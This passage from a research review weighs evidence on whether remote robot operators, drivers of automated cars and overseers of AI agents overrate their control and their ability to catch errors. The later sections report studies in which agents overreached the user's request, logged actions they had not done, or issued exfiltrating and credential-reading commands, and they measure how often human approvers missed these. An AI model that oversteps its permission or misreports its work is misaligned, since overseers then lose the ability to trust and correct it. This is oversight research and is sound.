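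Weidensager and colleagues suggest that their camera, only a metre above the ground, made distances look too long. That may be part of the explanation, but the Jeep's cameras were on its roof, about two metres up, and people still overestimated distances with them.

Weidensager and colleagues' distance results are also less clear than their gap results. When people estimated distances in metres, their answers averaged 99.3% of the true figure, so distance errors can't easily explain why the same people accepted gaps that were too narrow. When they drove the vehicle to a specified distance from a target, the average was 110.7%, which the researchers count as overestimation. That reading is open to doubt, because if the figure means that people told to stop one metre away typically stopped at 1.11 metres, they left too much room, as they would if the target looked nearer than it was.

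Operators are not always poor judges of distance, either. In *Radial Outflow in Teleoperation* (Gomer, 2007), 12 people drove a toy tank 30 cm towards a white cube in a black corridor and then placed the tank at a set distance from the cube. They managed this whether the camera stayed still on the tank or slid back and forth on rails to give extra depth cues. Gomer concluded that operators can judge distance if the robot moves enough.

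But a lone cube straight ahead is an easy target. Gomer cites an experiment by Sekmen and colleagues (2003) in which 84% of operators needed sonar readings to avoid collisions, because the camera gave too little depth information about objects near the robot.

Movement has had inconsistent effects on judgments of width. In one Clemson experiment, the estimates of people who couldn't see the robot's approach had no reliable relation to the real widths. Butler's students did equally well with moving and still pictures. Butler points out that the students saw both kinds of picture mixed together, and that the evenly spaced blocks of a side wall may have given them a scale.

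### Reaching with a robot's arm

The simulated bomb-disposal arm is the closest of these cases to reaching in a headset. In *Affordances as a Means to Assess Human-Sensor-Robot Performance*, Murphy and Morison (2016) liken the barest of the simulation's three scenes, which had no ground or shadows, to working underwater. In that scene, the zone of mixed answers was 84% of the arm's length. A middle scene added textured ground, as in a collapsed building, and the zone shrank to 63%. The richest scene also had texture on the target and a light that cast shadows, much like direct sun, and the zone shrank to 44%.

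The far edge of the zone, beyond which people mostly answered "unreachable", came closer with each added set of cues. The near edge, inside which they mostly answered "reachable", did not differ detectably between scenes. With fewer cues, people were apparently more willing to call distant targets reachable, but no more doubtful about near ones.

This result resembles overestimation but doesn't establish it. If the arm can reach 100 cm, a zone 84 cm wide could be centred on that distance, running from 58 to 142 cm. It could also run from 30 to 114 cm, which would mean people were mostly too cautious. Murphy and Morison also describe reach judgments as poorer by camera than in direct view, but they compare their results with earlier studies of direct reaching, not with direct judgments by the same 12 people.

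### Can this operator steer it through?

Jones, Brian Johnson and Elizabeth Schmidlin (2011) come closest to measuring whether operators overestimate their control. They had people drive a rescue robot through openings in various structures and compared their judgments with their driving. According to *Practice can make search-and-rescue robot operators more accurate*, untrained operators were surprisingly accurate at judging the robot's size against the opening, but they overestimated how well they could guide it through. An earlier experiment on the same two judgments had a similar result.

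The two judgments can come apart because nobody steers perfectly straight. An operator needs enough room for the robot and for their own steering errors:

width needed = robot's width + 2 × largest sideways steering error

If a robot is 50 cm wide and its operator drifts by up to 5 cm to either side, they need an opening of 60 cm. If they believe they drift by only 2 cm, they will accept an opening of 54 cm and can still hit the wall, even if they see both the robot and the gap perfectly.

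Asking about size and steering separately helps show whether operators' errors come from a distorted view or a mistaken belief about their ability, which can't be determined from yes-or-no reach tests. These operators judged size accurately, so a distorted view of the gap is unlikely to explain why they were wrong about driving through it. Similarly, an overseer could understand well what an AI agent was supposed to do but misjudge how often they would notice if it did something else.

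However, these operators may have overrated the robot's handling rather than their own skill, since people who have never driven a particular robot don't know how sharply it turns or how quickly it responds. Asking them whether another beginner could drive it through would help test this. If they were just as optimistic about a stranger, their mistake would mainly be about the robot. Their judgments improved with practice, but that fits either explanation, because practice teaches people about both the robot and their own skill.

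The summary gives no figure for the overestimate, so it isn't clear whether people overestimate their steering or their reach more. The accurate size judgments also conflict with the Clemson results, in which people accepted openings 7 to 10 cm too narrow. The camera could explain the difference. In Butler's experiment, showing the robot's front end in the picture removed nearly all of the error for a gap as wide as the robot.

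### Do operators notice when they can't tell?

Operators who know that the picture is unreliable can slow down or look from another angle, so it matters whether they recognise their own uncertainty. Murphy and Morison report that operators in the field have to deliberate about whether a robot fits or can reach something. In one test of robot arms, expert operators often spent minutes trying to work out where the arm was, without moving it. They presumably did not take their control for granted, although they could hesitate for a long time and still make the wrong choice.

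Some beginners notice the problem too. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) had 24 people in Canada move a bottle 40 cm with two robots, one in the same room and the other in Japan. Participants watched both robots by video, from the front and the side. Two wrote that they had trouble perceiving depth and that this hurt their sense of control. Comments were optional, so others may have felt the same without saying so.

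Capy and colleagues did not ask participants to predict how well they would do, so the study can't show whether anyone overestimated their control. The other results suggest that participants' impressions did not closely match their performance. With the nearby robot, 96% of participants completed the task, compared with 75% with the robot in Japan, yet their ratings of workload and responsiveness did not differ significantly. They rated the robot in Japan as slightly less competent. But the two robots were different models and gripped different bottles in different ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

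Weidensager and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between confidence and performance. In half of the trials, they laid a grid of known size over the video to help people judge distances. Eleven of the 16 participants felt that it helped, but it had no significant effect on their distance estimates. Weidensager and colleagues suggest that the grid created "a false sense of confidence", but some of the eleven may have been right. With the grid, errors in the driving task were 6.6 percentage points smaller on average, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the grid had no effect. For the gap that was 4 cm too narrow, correct answers rose from 31% to 44%, though spoken estimates became slightly worse. The experiment had too few participants to distinguish a small benefit from none.

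People may also give themselves credit for coping with a poor connection. In *Operating in the Unknown*, a simulator study of remote driving, participants who knew about the signal delay attributed their performance to their own ability to adapt. It is unclear whether they were right, because drivers who really had adapted would say the same.

### Which claims about operators hold?

The best-supported claim is that people looking through a robot's camera tend to accept gaps that are too narrow for it. Three research groups found this bias, using vehicles from small laboratory robots to a Jeep. The strength of the bias depends on the camera and on whether the robot is visible in the image. People mainly misjudge the scene or the machine, and someone who was only watching would make the same error.

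The evidence that operators overrate their own control is narrower and comes from untrained drivers in experiments by Jones and his co-workers. It is still more useful for thinking about AI oversight, because those drivers misjudged what they could do even though they had judged the robot and the opening correctly.

These results don't show that operators generally underestimate remote distances or fail to notice when the picture is poor. They also can't be assumed to apply to professionals, because most participants in the Clemson, Weidensager and Capy experiments were students or members of a university. Observations of experienced operators suggest hesitation at least as much as overconfidence.

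## What happens when an operator stops steering and starts monitoring?

Some operators have to give up direct control because the signal delay is too long. Fong and colleagues note that steering a robot directly, with force feedback and live stereo video, is possible only if the delay is 25 milliseconds or less, which rules it out for the Mars rovers. Other people hand over the steering because the machine does it well, as pilots do with an autopilot and drivers with lane-keeping systems.

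Monitoring of this kind falls between driving a robot through a gap and checking an AI agent's work. The person no longer steers, but the machine still moves through physical space, and researchers can see whether the person steps in on time. The untrained drivers in the driveability experiments overrated how well they could steer a robot, and someone monitoring a machine has to judge how well they would steer if they suddenly had to take over.

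### What changes for the person

A driver who turns the wheel slightly too far sees the car drift and corrects it. These corrections happen many times a minute and show the driver how well they are steering. When the car steers itself, the driver loses this feedback. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (2021) explains that active steering also helps drivers predict where the car is heading. In that study, people looked farther ahead when the car steered itself and followed each point on the road for a shorter time, possibly because they were less certain of the car's path.

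A good system also fails too rarely for people to learn much from its failures. If a car needs help once every 500 hours and its owner drives it 250 hours a year, the owner will have to step in about once every two years. In the meantime, drivers get home safely whether or not they could cope with a failure, so they have no reason to revise their opinion of their own ability.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) points out that drivers who have to take over when automation fails need time to regain awareness of the road and of what the car is doing, and that a sudden failure may not give them that time. They may also steer worse. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Navarro and others in which people had to avoid obstacles. Those who took over from automatic steering strayed farther sideways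 and came closer to a collision than people who had been steering all along.

### Losing track of the situation

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to make decisions, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept.

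Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency, lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. If so, people can look at the same information as before and understand less of it because they no longer use it to make decisions. A clearer display might then do little for someone who only has to approve the machine's choices.

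A later meta-analysis of 18 studies from other fields, such as aviation and process control, found similar problems (Onnasch and others, 2013, cited in Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). More automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

Someone can lose track of a situation and know it, so none of this shows that people overestimate themselves. But it does suggest how an accurate self-assessment could become an overestimate. Suppose an operator can deal with 90% of problems while steering but only 70% while monitoring. If they still believe they can deal with 90%, their judged-to-actual ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.29 (90 ÷ 70), even though they haven't become more confident.

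### Seeing an obstacle and hitting it

Victor and colleagues tested whether people can step in after a long period of faultless automation. They recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself around a test track at up to 70 km/h, following another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The driver then had about three seconds to react.

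In the first experiment, the car braked by itself. The 30 drivers were told that it was designed to manage the whole route but that they should still supervise it. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared. Six drivers steered around the obstacle, but only one started steering before the car braked.

These drivers' accounts of their own reactions were not very reliable. Two of the six who steered did not know they had. Another ten took no action but said afterwards that they had felt an impulse to brake or steer before the car braked. Some of the ten might have acted in time if the car hadn't braked, but a remembered impulse is weak evidence of that.

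In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the object. Drivers received warnings if they looked away too much, and some also received warnings if they took their hands off the wheel:

| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual, eye reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training, eye reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, eye and hand reminders | 30 | 9 (30%) |

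Overall, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. Sixty of the drivers had received half an hour of training, including a video explaining that the car did not detect obstacles in the road, and 16 of those 60 crashed. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With so few drivers, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit from training, but they show that telling people about a limitation is not enough.

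The 16 drivers who received only the manual also had a warning of sorts when their car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined videos of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Only about half of those who crashed had started to steer before the impact, and none had braked. Holding the wheel didn't help people steer sooner.

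Attention may still have mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. Most of the drivers who crashed were watching at the end, but they may have started too late to understand what was happening.

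The 28% figure probably does not apply to ordinary roads. The drivers knew they were in a study, with test leaders in the back seat, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene.

### Did the drivers misjudge the car or themselves?

Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust.

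However, the drivers rated their trust after they knew what had happened. Someone who has just watched the car hit a bag may explain their inaction by saying they trusted the car, while someone who grabbed the wheel may conclude they can't have trusted it much. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome might have influenced the answers, so the ratings can't show how much of the difference trust caused.

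A mistaken belief about the car is different from overconfidence in one's own driving, which should make people take over more readily. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) studied people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could choose between manual and automatic control. Participants generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true.

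By that rule, a driver who thinks that the car has a 95% chance of avoiding an obstacle and that they have a 90% chance themselves will leave it to the car. They may be wrong about both figures. But their inaction reveals only that they rated the car above themselves, so missed takeovers can't be counted as evidence that people overrate their own skill. (How to separate these two beliefs when the machine is an AI agent is a question for later.)

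Drivers could be slower to act if they are confident that they can wait to see whether the car will respond and still take over if it doesn't. One driver who crashed recalled first thinking that the car "might handle this". A driver who believes one second is enough to steer around an obstacle, but actually needs two, may wait too long to avoid it.

The timing is consistent with this explanation. In the analysis by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers who reported high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object (about 21 metres at 70 km/h), and those who reported low trust began 1.9 seconds before (about 37 metres). However, 11 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they realised too late that they had to act. They may not have waited on purpose, in which case they made no judgment about how long they could wait.

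Researchers could help settle this by asking drivers, "If something appeared in the lane and the car did nothing, how likely would you be to avoid it?", and then testing them. In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, 72% of drivers avoided the object, so an average prediction well above 72% from similar drivers would show overestimation. Searches found no study that had drivers or pilots predict their own takeover performance and then tested it.

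The nearest evidence is either self-assessments with no test of performance, or accidents with no earlier self-assessment to compare them with. A blog post from the London School of Economics describes two groups of drivers who used Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. One group had learned how the system tended to behave and prepared their responses, and they became more confident that they were in control and could cope. The other group trusted the system less and was less sure it understood when the system might behave unexpectedly. Nobody measured how well the drivers took over from the system, so either group could have been right about itself.

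*Modeling operator self-assessment in human-autonomy teaming settings* (Cummings, Li and Zhu, 2022) cites a news report that investigators blamed a pilot's "overconfidence" for the crash of a Reaper drone in Afghanistan. The case is relevant because the pilot was a remote operator, but investigators look for causes only after something has gone wrong, so their reports don't include equally confident pilots who landed safely.

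### Why people may feel less in control

If operators overestimate their ability because steering makes them feel in control, monitoring should reduce the error. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of causing events through one's own actions. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) found that this sense weakens as a machine takes over more of the work.

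Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the person or the system had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out. At the lowest of the four levels of automation, the person did all of this. At the second, the system chose the heading. At the third, the system also entered it, and the person only pressed the button. At the highest, the person just watched.

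After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with each increase in automation.

Berberian and colleagues also used an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people do something voluntarily, the time between their action and its effect tends to seem shorter than it is. On each trial, participants estimated the delay between the command and a message showing whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. The more the system did, the longer the delay seemed, except at 0.75 seconds, where automation made no significant difference.

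One weakness is that participants pressed no button at the highest level, so they had to time the delay from a light and a sound. That can't explain the differences among the other three levels, where they pressed the same button and still felt less responsible when the system had done more beforehand. This suggests that both choosing an action and carrying it out contribute to the feeling of control.

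Other experiments support this. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes one in which people felt more agency when they had more options, and least when they had only one. In another, people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to do something than when they did it themselves. An overseer who gives an AI agent a task is in a somewhat similar position to the people giving orders, although that experiment involved coercion between people.

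These findings count against the idea that operators' overestimates simply carry over to overseers. Both could be overconfident, but an overseer's error is unlikely to come from a strong feeling of causing what the machine does. That feeling may not explain all of the operator's error either, since people in the headset experiment by Gagnon and colleagues overestimated their reach while their arms were at their sides.

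### Feeling less in control and still overrating a takeover

The ratings that Berberian and colleagues collected measure people's sense of having caused an outcome. Someone who monitors a machine also needs to judge whether they could take over if they had to, and that judgment can differ from their sense of having caused the outcome. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal rightly doesn't feel that they are driving the car, but they may be quite sure that they could stop it, and they might be mistaken about that.

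To take over successfully, a person has to notice the problem, realise that the machine won't deal with it, and then act correctly in time. With invented numbers:

chance of success = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

A good driver may think mainly about the last step, because they know how to avoid obstacles. They will then put their overall chance of success at 90% when it is 73%, an overestimate by a factor of 1.23. They could make this mistake even if they judged their driving skill correctly and felt that the car, not they, was in control. Many of the drivers who crashed in the experiments by Victor and colleagues seem to have failed at the middle step, since they saw the object but expected the car to avoid it.

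The feeling of control may also affect real ability. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) mentions a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one reason people perform badly when automation fails. If that is right, automation lowers both the feeling and the ability, and people who noticed that they felt less in control could treat it as a warning. Berberian and colleagues did not test this, because no participant had to take over the aircraft after a failure. They left open for future research whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

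### How well does confidence track accuracy?

People who can't test their takeover skills might still notice when they are unsure and look again. Two studies of simulated robots give some idea of how reliable such doubts are, but only for people who are steering and still get a result from every movement.

In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online. In each of 100 trials, participants drove two identical-looking robots towards a narrow doorway for six seconds each. One robot responded to the controls after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. Participants chose the robot they thought responded faster and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The difference in delay shrank after two right answers in a row and grew after a wrong one, so most people were right about two thirds of the time.

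Nguyen and colleagues measured how well confidence tracked accuracy using AUROC2, the chance that a person gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if someone rates three right answers 4, 3 and 2, and two wrong answers 3 and 1, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in four pairs and ties in one, so the score is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer got a higher rating than every wrong one.

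The average score for the 80 people in the analysis was about 0.6. Twenty-five scored above 0.65, and 26 scored below 0.55, which is close to chance. Even that average may be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the same rating on more than 95 trials, and a person who is equally sure of every answer scores about 0.5.

*Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same task and reports a slightly higher average of 0.65, with individual scores from 0.45 to 0.85. People's doubts therefore ranged from useful to nearly worthless. Someone who rechecks only when unsure while monitoring will miss many of their mistakes if they feel about as sure when they are wrong as when they are right.

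These scores do not show that anyone was overconfident. If a person who usually answers 1, 2 or 3 added one point to every rating, they would be more confident throughout but have the same AUROC2. Ratings on a four-point scale also don't correspond to agreed percentages, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration gap. In the first study, Nguyen and colleagues argue that adjusting the difficulty prevented people from being over- or underconfident. The adjustment kept accuracy fairly steady, but participants could still answer "4" when they were only 67% likely to be right.

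In the first study, Nguyen and colleagues paired participants' answers on a computer after the experiment. When two people disagreed, choosing the more confident person's answer gave better results on average than always following the more accurate person. This was not true for pairs in which both people's confidence tracked their accuracy poorly.

In the second study, another 100 people did the task with an AI adviser, and the researchers again analysed data from 80 of them. The adviser was right 70% of the time and rated its own confidence from 1 to 4. Participants chose a robot, saw the adviser's choice and confidence rating, and could then change their choice. When participants and the adviser disagreed at first, participants' final choices were right more often than their initial ones, but a rule that took whichever answer had the higher confidence rating did better than letting the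 person decide.

The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper gives the rule's accuracy with the better adviser as 64% in one place and 75% in another. The rule worked less well when the adviser's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, because the rule could then replace a person's right answer with a wrong one that the adviser was more confident in.

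## How well do people find the errors of AI agents, and how well do they think they do?

Researchers who know which of an agent's results are wrong can fairly easily measure what share of the errors an overseer finds. They could also ask overseers to estimate that share, but hardly any researchers have done so. Most studies ask how sure people are about one answer or one piece of work, so the exact wording of the question matters.

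### Checking a web agent's results

The aquarium task comes from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Each study had twelve participants, but eight people took part in both of the first two, so there were 28 in all. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its trace as a written log with screenshots, beside a live view of the browser.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate the savings on aquarium passes. Excluding runs that timed out or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

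The one failed pizza order shows how someone can check an agent's work and still miss an error. The participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries to the pizza. The agent's log reported three items added, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two:

Items the participant wanted: 3
Items according to the log: 3
Items in the cart: 2

The log matched the request, which showed that the agent had understood what to buy. Only the cart could show whether it had succeeded, and the participant could have looked there. Someone who read only the log could still honestly say that they had checked the agent's work.

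Some of the 16 failures were errors that participants noticed but tolerated or couldn't fix, so the failure counts don't measure how often people miss errors. One participant noticed that they had received only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway. The three participants who spotted the estimated youth price still didn't arrive at the right total.

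The second study gives a cleaner measure. Participants looked at tasks that the agent had already finished and judged whether each result was correct. They used three trial displays, which the researchers had put together by hand:

| Display | What it showed | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% |
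| Citation | A written answer with phrases that opened the supporting screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so the best and worst displays differ by six judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so the specification may have done better partly because its errors were easier to find. People took about nine minutes per wrong result with the specification, compared with five with the citation display.

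People who accepted a wrong result most often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". But a sensible plan can still produce a wrong number if one step is done badly, and a flowchart shows the plan better than it shows the individual steps.

At least six of the twelve participants believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. This is the most direct sign in the three studies that people misjudged their own checking, although it comes from what they said and wrote during the task, not from a rating. Participants did have some idea of what helped them. Eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would support checking. On average, they put the agent's full original trace first, followed by the specification, the citation display and the flowchart. The detection rates for the last three followed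 the same order.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification and compared it with a copy of the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight finished tasks, four with each display, and half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. For each task, they answered "Is this result correct?" and then rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 7.

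The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants missed an error, for example, their average confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new display:

difference in confidence = 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18
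typical spread = about 1.35
1.18 ÷ 1.35 = 0.87, or about 0.85 after the correction

Participants who correctly identified a wrong result took 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65). Accuracy over all tasks rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18).

Participants caught 13 of the 24 errors (54%) with each display, so the small gain did not come from finding more errors. They gave 48 verdicts with each display and got 35 right with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The averages in the paper imply that they wrongly rejected two sound results with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, which accounts for the whole difference.

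The confidence ratings changed more:

| What the participant did | Confidence, ordinary trace | Confidence, new display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the right ones. Rechecking every accepted result they doubted would therefore have caught some of the errors they had missed. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both, so rechecking the results they doubted would have helped little. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's green ticks may partly explain this. The display showed a tick even when the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

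These results are fragile. They include only 11 missed errors per display, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The interval for how much faster people found errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94) doesn't rule out a worthwhile improvement. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which few overseers would have time to do at work.

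The rating also measures something narrower than "overconfidence" suggests, because participants rated only their confidence in their verdict on one result. If they judged the result correct, their rating amounted to confidence in the agent's answer, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe it that way. A participant could be nearly certain that a result was right because the agent usually is, while thinking they were very bad at finding errors. And when participants with the ordinary trace missed an error, their average confidence was below the midpoint of the scale, so they weren't very sure of themselves.

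### What other overseers rated

Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to testing what people think of their own checking. They had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. They had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

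In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. If a member paid $50 and received a $50 refund, the balance should have been zero, but the code would give $50. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. Participants had to think to check refunds or spot the mistake by reading the code.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. In 65 cases they went beyond the required check, but in 23 of these they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. As with the pizza order, many people who missed an error could truthfully remember having checked.

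After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. When they had missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%), and their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than when they had fixed it.

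Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than those who gave themselves low ones. An overseer's feeling of having checked a piece of work less carefully than usual may therefore be worth acting on, but a general belief that one is a careful checker is weak evidence of careful checking.

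However, participants gave the ratings after they had finished, so finding a hidden bug may have made them feel more thorough and raised their ratings. To find out whether feeling less thorough can warn people that they missed a bug, researchers would need to ask for the rating before participants know whether there was one to find.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but Dissanayake and colleagues note that the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. This fits Moore and Healy's model, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

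*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) also found that confidence did not fall when accuracy did. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program, for example that a list is in alphabetical order. The study asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and reported similar confidence in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The programmers were checking a model's text, not an agent's actions, and they were again rating their confidence in their own verdicts.

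This result and those for the trial displays suggest that overseers are better at accepting good work than at rejecting bad work. Participants in Gagnon and colleagues' headset experiment also said yes too often, but perhaps for a different reason. They lost nothing by wrongly saying yes, while an overseer who says yes avoids the work of finding out what is wrong.

None of these researchers asked participants how many errors they had caught over a whole set of tasks. Searches found no study that compared overseers' predictions or estimates of their own detection rate with the actual rate. One programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues informally gave something close to such an estimate. This participant had failed one of the first three tasks but said, "I thought I had done well on all three". That would be a ratio of 1.5 between the tasks judged correct and those actually correct,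 based on one person's recollection.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail, such as exceeding their authority, misreporting what they did, or using up time and money without making progress. Participants rated how severe each failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. They considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, so they evidently didn't assume they would catch the most serious ones.

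Users who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, perhaps because they had learned what to look for. But people can report only the failures they discovered, so this group leaves out everyone who had the same failure and missed it. Fewer participants reported exposure of sensitive information than any other failure, which may mean that it is rare or that users seldom discover it. Mittal and colleagues did not test whether participants could detect the failures they rated.

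### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask the overseer for permission before some actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The overseer then has to recognise a harmful request among many harmless ones, usually while working on something else.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including two that read private financial data or personal messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

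People who set rules blocked less of the overreach than people who decided on each action, by 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved many actions they could have stopped. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, the person had explicitly approved 133.

At four rules each, 140 rules means this group had 35 people, and at seven overreaching actions each, they saw 245 in total. They therefore blocked about 40% of them, while the group that decided on every action blocked about 60%. Not every approval was necessarily an oversight, because some participants may have noticed that the agent was doing more than they had asked and been happy with it.

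In a browser game, players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The share of harmful commands that players approved depended on the type:

| Type of harmful command | Missed |
|---|---|
| Openly destructive, such as deleting every file | 12% |
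| Lasting changes to the system, such as a hidden scheduled task | 24% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33% |
| Reading things outside the task, such as stored login keys | 35% |

Players wrongly approved one command, "npm run analyze", 65% of the time. It looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's log, just above the permission request, showed that this script would send data to an outside server. The log was accurate, unlike the one in the pizza order, which the participant believed even though it was wrong.

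Players also refused many harmless commands. 59% blocked one that pointed the software to a company's internal package store. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A run had about ten commands on average, and roughly a third were harmful, so catching every threat usually meant catching three or four. 7% of players approved everything.

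*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission requests, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

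Anthropic used these results to argue for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do any harm. But many of them would have had to be indifferent to explain why 86% approved the command.

The detection rates in these studies vary widely, as does the share of bad items that people faced:

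| | Share of items that were bad | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 50% | 54% |
| Yan, group that decided on every action | 39% | about 60% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | about 34% | 66% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 33% | 39% (fixed) |
| Anthropic, paid testers | one request per session | 14% |

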